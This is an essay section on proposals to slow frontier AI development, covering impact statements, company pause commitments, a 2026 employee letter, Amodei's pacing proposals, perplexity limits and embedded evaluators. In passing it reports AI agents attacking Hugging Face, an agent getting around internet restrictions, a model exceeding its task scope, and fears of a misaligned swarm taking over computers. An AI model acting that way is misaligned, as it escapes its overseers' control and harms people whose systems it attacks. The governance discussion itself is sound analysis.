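| What others could check | Papers, grants and colleagues' work | Papers, grants and years of preparation | Large data centres, but not easily what runs in them |

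The most obvious difference is money. Axios reported that roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to hopes for AI, so millions of people who have never trained a model could lose money in a long pause. The number of companies is less discouraging, since there are probably fewer at the frontier of AI than there were laboratories that could join genes in 1974. But the biologists could name two dangerous kinds of experiment. AI researchers can't easily say which training run would be dangerous, because the same run may make a model better at both tutoring and hacking.

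### Impact statements and professional codes

AI researchers have tried gentler measures than a pause. In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS told authors to add a section on their work's broader impact, including possible harm. They later reported that about 9% of submissions had no such section and that most authors wrote around 100 words. Out of more than 9,000 submissions, they sent 13 to ethics reviewers and rejected four on ethical grounds.

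Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 of the statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. Authors wrote about bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, but varied widely in how specific they were and how sure they sounded. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues (2022) gathered the statements from all accepted papers for *AI Ethics Statements*. They concluded that conferences need to give authors better incentives and clearer guidance.

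Authors had an incentive to play down risks, since describing a serious danger gave referees a reason to worry about a paper, and competitors could write that the requirement didn't apply to theirs. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist. One of its many questions was whether authors had discussed possible harm to society, and they could answer no if they explained why. Both versions may have made some people think, but NeurIPS didn't use either to ask researchers to stop their work.

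Professional codes set a higher standard on paper. The Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society of computer scientists, revised its code of ethics in 2018. Under the code, members should take extraordinary care with machine learning. If they can't reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess them often or not deploy the system. Taken literally, that could rule out deploying most frontier models, depending on how frequent the reassessments must be.

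Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics changes people's decisions. They gave eleven short ethical dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and told some of them to consider the code. This made no significant difference to their answers. Hypothetical dilemmas are a weak test, because the code might matter more to someone arguing with a real manager. But the Association's main punishment is expulsion, and researchers don't need to be members to train models.

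A licence would have more force. If a structural engineer refuses to approve an unsafe bridge, her employer has to find another licensed engineer, who would risk his own licence by signing. That weakens the excuse that someone else would sign if she didn't. AI researchers have no such licence, and it would be hard to create one before the field agrees on what a safe model is.

### Promises to pause

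In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training stronger models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. Other companies later published similar policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its most severe risks below an acceptable level. These promises are sometimes called if-then commitments: if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, then the company must have a certain protection in place.

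In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) defended such commitments as early drafts. He admitted that they were often vague and poorly justified, but thought companies could improve them much faster than they could produce a mature risk management system. His argument is reasonable for the details of a safety test but less reassuring for the promise to stop, since a company can also revise that promise just when it becomes hard to keep.

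Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

A conditional promise to stop can make sense in an assurance game, where each company would prefer to stop if it were confident the others would too. A company that stops while reckless rivals carry on may only lose the market to them. But if every company waits until it has a large lead, and the leaders are close together, none of them will stop. Conditional promises work better if a company promises to stop if its rivals do and gives them a way to check.

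*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes a more unusual promise from OpenAI's charter. If a careful project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with that project and start helping it. But OpenAI decides whether a project is careful enough to qualify.

The companies have paused for shorter periods. Sam Altman said the attack on Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause its training, and the company announced in August that it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It paused again in September after an agent got around its internet restrictions. It also shelved a planned Astra model that had gone beyond the scope of its tasks, as ITPro noted in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company can evidently stop for a while and survive. But OpenAI was responding to failures in its own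 systems that could have hurt its business, so these pauses are weak evidence of whether it would stop for a danger that hadn't yet embarrassed it.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier companies published "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without necessarily halting research. The signatories wrote that AI research might soon be largely automated and outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing.

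Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the signatories' request as one for help in building tools to slow AI if that ever becomes necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so people could sign even if they disagreed about the danger or thought a slowdown premature. Signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

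In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz reproduced an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind had signed the letter by the first evening. Many of the others may not have seen it by then. He thought a much larger share of the best-known researchers had signed. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267, nearly a quarter, were anonymous.

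Geoff Penington of OpenAI commented that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, and "right now I kind of wish it was harder". John Schulman, who by then ran research at Thinking Machines, said that the letter helped create common knowledge, meaning that people now knew that others saw a possible need to coordinate, and knew that the others knew it too. He also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms for coordination before the government got involved, according to ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

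Players in an assurance game lack common knowledge, so the letter may have done some good even if Washington ignored it. In a prisoner's dilemma, it wouldn't give players a reason to cooperate. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the letter was too soft. He wrote that experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%. If they disagreed in the same way about whether a bridge would collapse, he argued, someone would close it at once, and its engineers wouldn't start by praising its potential to improve commutes. He may be right about the danger, but a letter with his wording would probably have attracted far fewer signatures from people who still build the models.

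### Amodei's proposals

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and argued that companies should slow down now. One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a more capable misaligned swarm might do. Amodei thought that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over a large share of the computers on the internet.

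He had seen little sense in the pause that thousands of people demanded in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He wrote that studying them was like learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models, however, behave badly in ways researchers can study. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time for alignment.

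He proposed three steps:

- Companies let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

An agreement between companies to delay new models could look like a breach of antitrust law, which exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to produce less. Felstead thinks even an unfounded fear of prosecution can discourage companies from cooperating. In 2024, American authorities withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. He suggests new guidance, or a law that protects genuine work on safety. Without either, a company lawyer can reasonably advise against the agreement that worried staff are asking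 for.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement. Regulators could stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Amodei gave no values for the thresholds, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

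The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to help build the next one, except for safety work. If one generation of models took 16 weeks to build the next, and each later generation took half as long as the one before, any number of generations would fit into 32 weeks. Adding an 11-week wait to each would allow only two in a year. Real training couldn't speed up forever, but the example shows why Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which in the same example would allow ten generations in the first year.

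Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and put new frontier releases on hold. Diario TI reported that more than 100 people, including leaders of capabilities work, would join the dozens of technical staff the company had already moved to safety and security. The transfers give some researchers a way to act on their fears without resigning.

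This is more than the February policy required. But Diario TI also reported that Amodei presented the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic told investors that his call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded AI couldn't be built safely. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find this out.

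### A number that companies could share

A limit on capabilities requires a way to measure them. Also in November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed log-perplexity as a measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* and published the company's own figures. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Researchers test it on text that they kept out of its training and record the probability, p, that it gave to each token that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p) over those tokens, so a lower score means better predictions.

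| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 and fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 and useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | New results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further abilities that nobody has identified |

The probabilities in the table assume natural logarithms. They rise slowly, but models' abilities changed a great deal along with them, and Pachocki says nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which score. He wants companies to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measures, and not to cross it until they can monitor models better in some specified way. He didn't say what the limit should be.

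A shared number would give AI researchers something like the 1974 list of banned experiments. By publishing its figures, OpenAI also showed competitors where it stood, which made the gesture more convincing. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Microsoft soon tested one of its own models on OpenAI's data and reported 0.819.

The measure has large gaps, and Pachocki names several of them. Companies use different test texts, and OpenAI's figures come from its internal code. Perplexity also misses improvements made after the first stage of training, including reasoning. Mowshowitz noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite coming nearly three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would therefore have missed most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025. Under such a limit, companies would put more effort into improvements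 that perplexity doesn't measure.

Anthropic had not published comparable figures by the end of November. Mowshowitz thought the reason might be the legal restrictions that followed its share listing and lasted until 14 December.

### What evaluators may see

Such agreements need someone to check the figures and look for secret training runs. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Amodei's view that embedded evaluators can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". He compares them to the officials who supervise some banks from the inside. Altman promised in September that OpenAI would give evaluators the same employee-like access.

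Six researchers from METR have worked with such access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz described their terms:

| Organisation | Task at OpenAI | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
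| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run in the first phase |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Faults and alignment during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI offers them unreleased models, source code and training data, which is much more than outsiders usually get. But none of the four can read its internal Slack messages, and they can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. Apollo can't publish what it learns from a conversation unless OpenAI confirms it in writing or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

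Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Boise State Public Radio reported both statements in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

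The critics are right that this isn't the access an employee has. Whether it is enough depends on what the evaluators are trying to find out. METR can learn a lot about how a model misbehaves from one training run and good data. But to verify a promise not to train a stronger model, evaluators would have to know about every run, and a company that chooses what they see could leave one out. Unplanned conversations matter so much because an ordinary employee might mention the missing run over lunch. None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

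OpenAI does have secrets worth protecting. An evaluator who works at several companies could carry a training method from one to another, even by accident, and so speed up the race. Long contracts, secure rooms and a ban on working for rivals could reduce that danger without shielding the company from unwelcome findings.

### Objections to pacing

#### China might not slow down

American companies and officials fear that a slowdown would let China take the lead. Anthropic has described a future in which Chinese companies overtake American ones and authoritarian governments set the rules for AI. The danger depends on the size of the American lead. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. A year's delay would use up all of it unless China also slowed down or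 lacked the chips to catch up.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America has ten times as much computing power as China. If so, export controls on chips could preserve much of the lead that America would lose by pacing. But controls also make an agreement harder to reach. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese reply to Amodei was that he was using a "Cold War playbook", and that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins".

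Some of the people who say America is in an AI race with China profit from that claim. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a newspaper advertisement in which the head of Scale AI, a company that supplied data to AI developers, told Trump that America must win "the AI War". China's progress can still be real, but this financial interest is a reason to ask how large the lead actually is before accepting that there is no time for a safety test.

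#### Delay has victims too

Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent one death in ten, delaying it by a year would mean six million more deaths. With about eight billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives on average if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.075 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% may find it easy to believe that a delay would cut it by that much, while LeCun would not.

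The calculation leaves out future generations, which favours delay, and assumes that companies would use the time well, which they might not. It also overstates the harm of limiting only the most powerful new models, because hospitals and laboratories could keep using the existing ones, and many have hardly begun to use them.

#### The leaders could lock in their position

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a small AI company, argues that rules written with the leading companies' help will suit those who can afford large legal teams. He also complains that Amodei discusses at length how to control AI but not how to control the officials who could switch it off. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his objections.

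Amodei would apply his rules only to frontier companies, which protects small ones until they become good enough to compete. Expensive audits favour companies that are already rich, but a shared limit on capabilities helps those that are behind, because the leaders have to stop at the limit while others catch up. Microsoft, at 0.819, could keep improving for some time under a limit that stopped OpenAI. The leaders therefore have less to gain from such a limit than they would if it entrenched them, as critics charge, and this may also make them less likely to accept one.

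Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to answer, because a government that can stop a dangerous training run can also threaten a company it dislikes. Courts can limit that power, but they can also limit it too much. According to Wiblin, Anthropic had privately circulated a draft federal bill under which only the Commerce Secretary could ask a court to halt training, and any order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. Wiblin suggested letting state attorneys general go to the same court, so that a request could still be made if the Secretary didn't act.

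#### The companies have their own reasons

Amodei published his September essay while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and some readers took it for marketing. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that AI companies were raising money for more capable systems while warning about them. A leading company could also gain from an agreement that spared it the cost of the next training run and let it keep selling its current model.

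The draft bill gives the suspicion some support, because it would have made the brake hard to use while Amodei was telling the public that one was necessary. His November principles are stronger. He now says that regulators should be able to block training and that states should remain free in most areas to go further than federal law. Anthropic presumably also gave something up by delaying six weeks, although outsiders can't tell how much of that time it would have needed anyway.

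Other critics think pacing is not enough. Representative Greg Casar, who with Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, replied to the November essay, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). A ban would also need a definition of the forbidden system and inspectors who could find one, so its supporters have reason to want the same measurements and access as those who only want to slow down.
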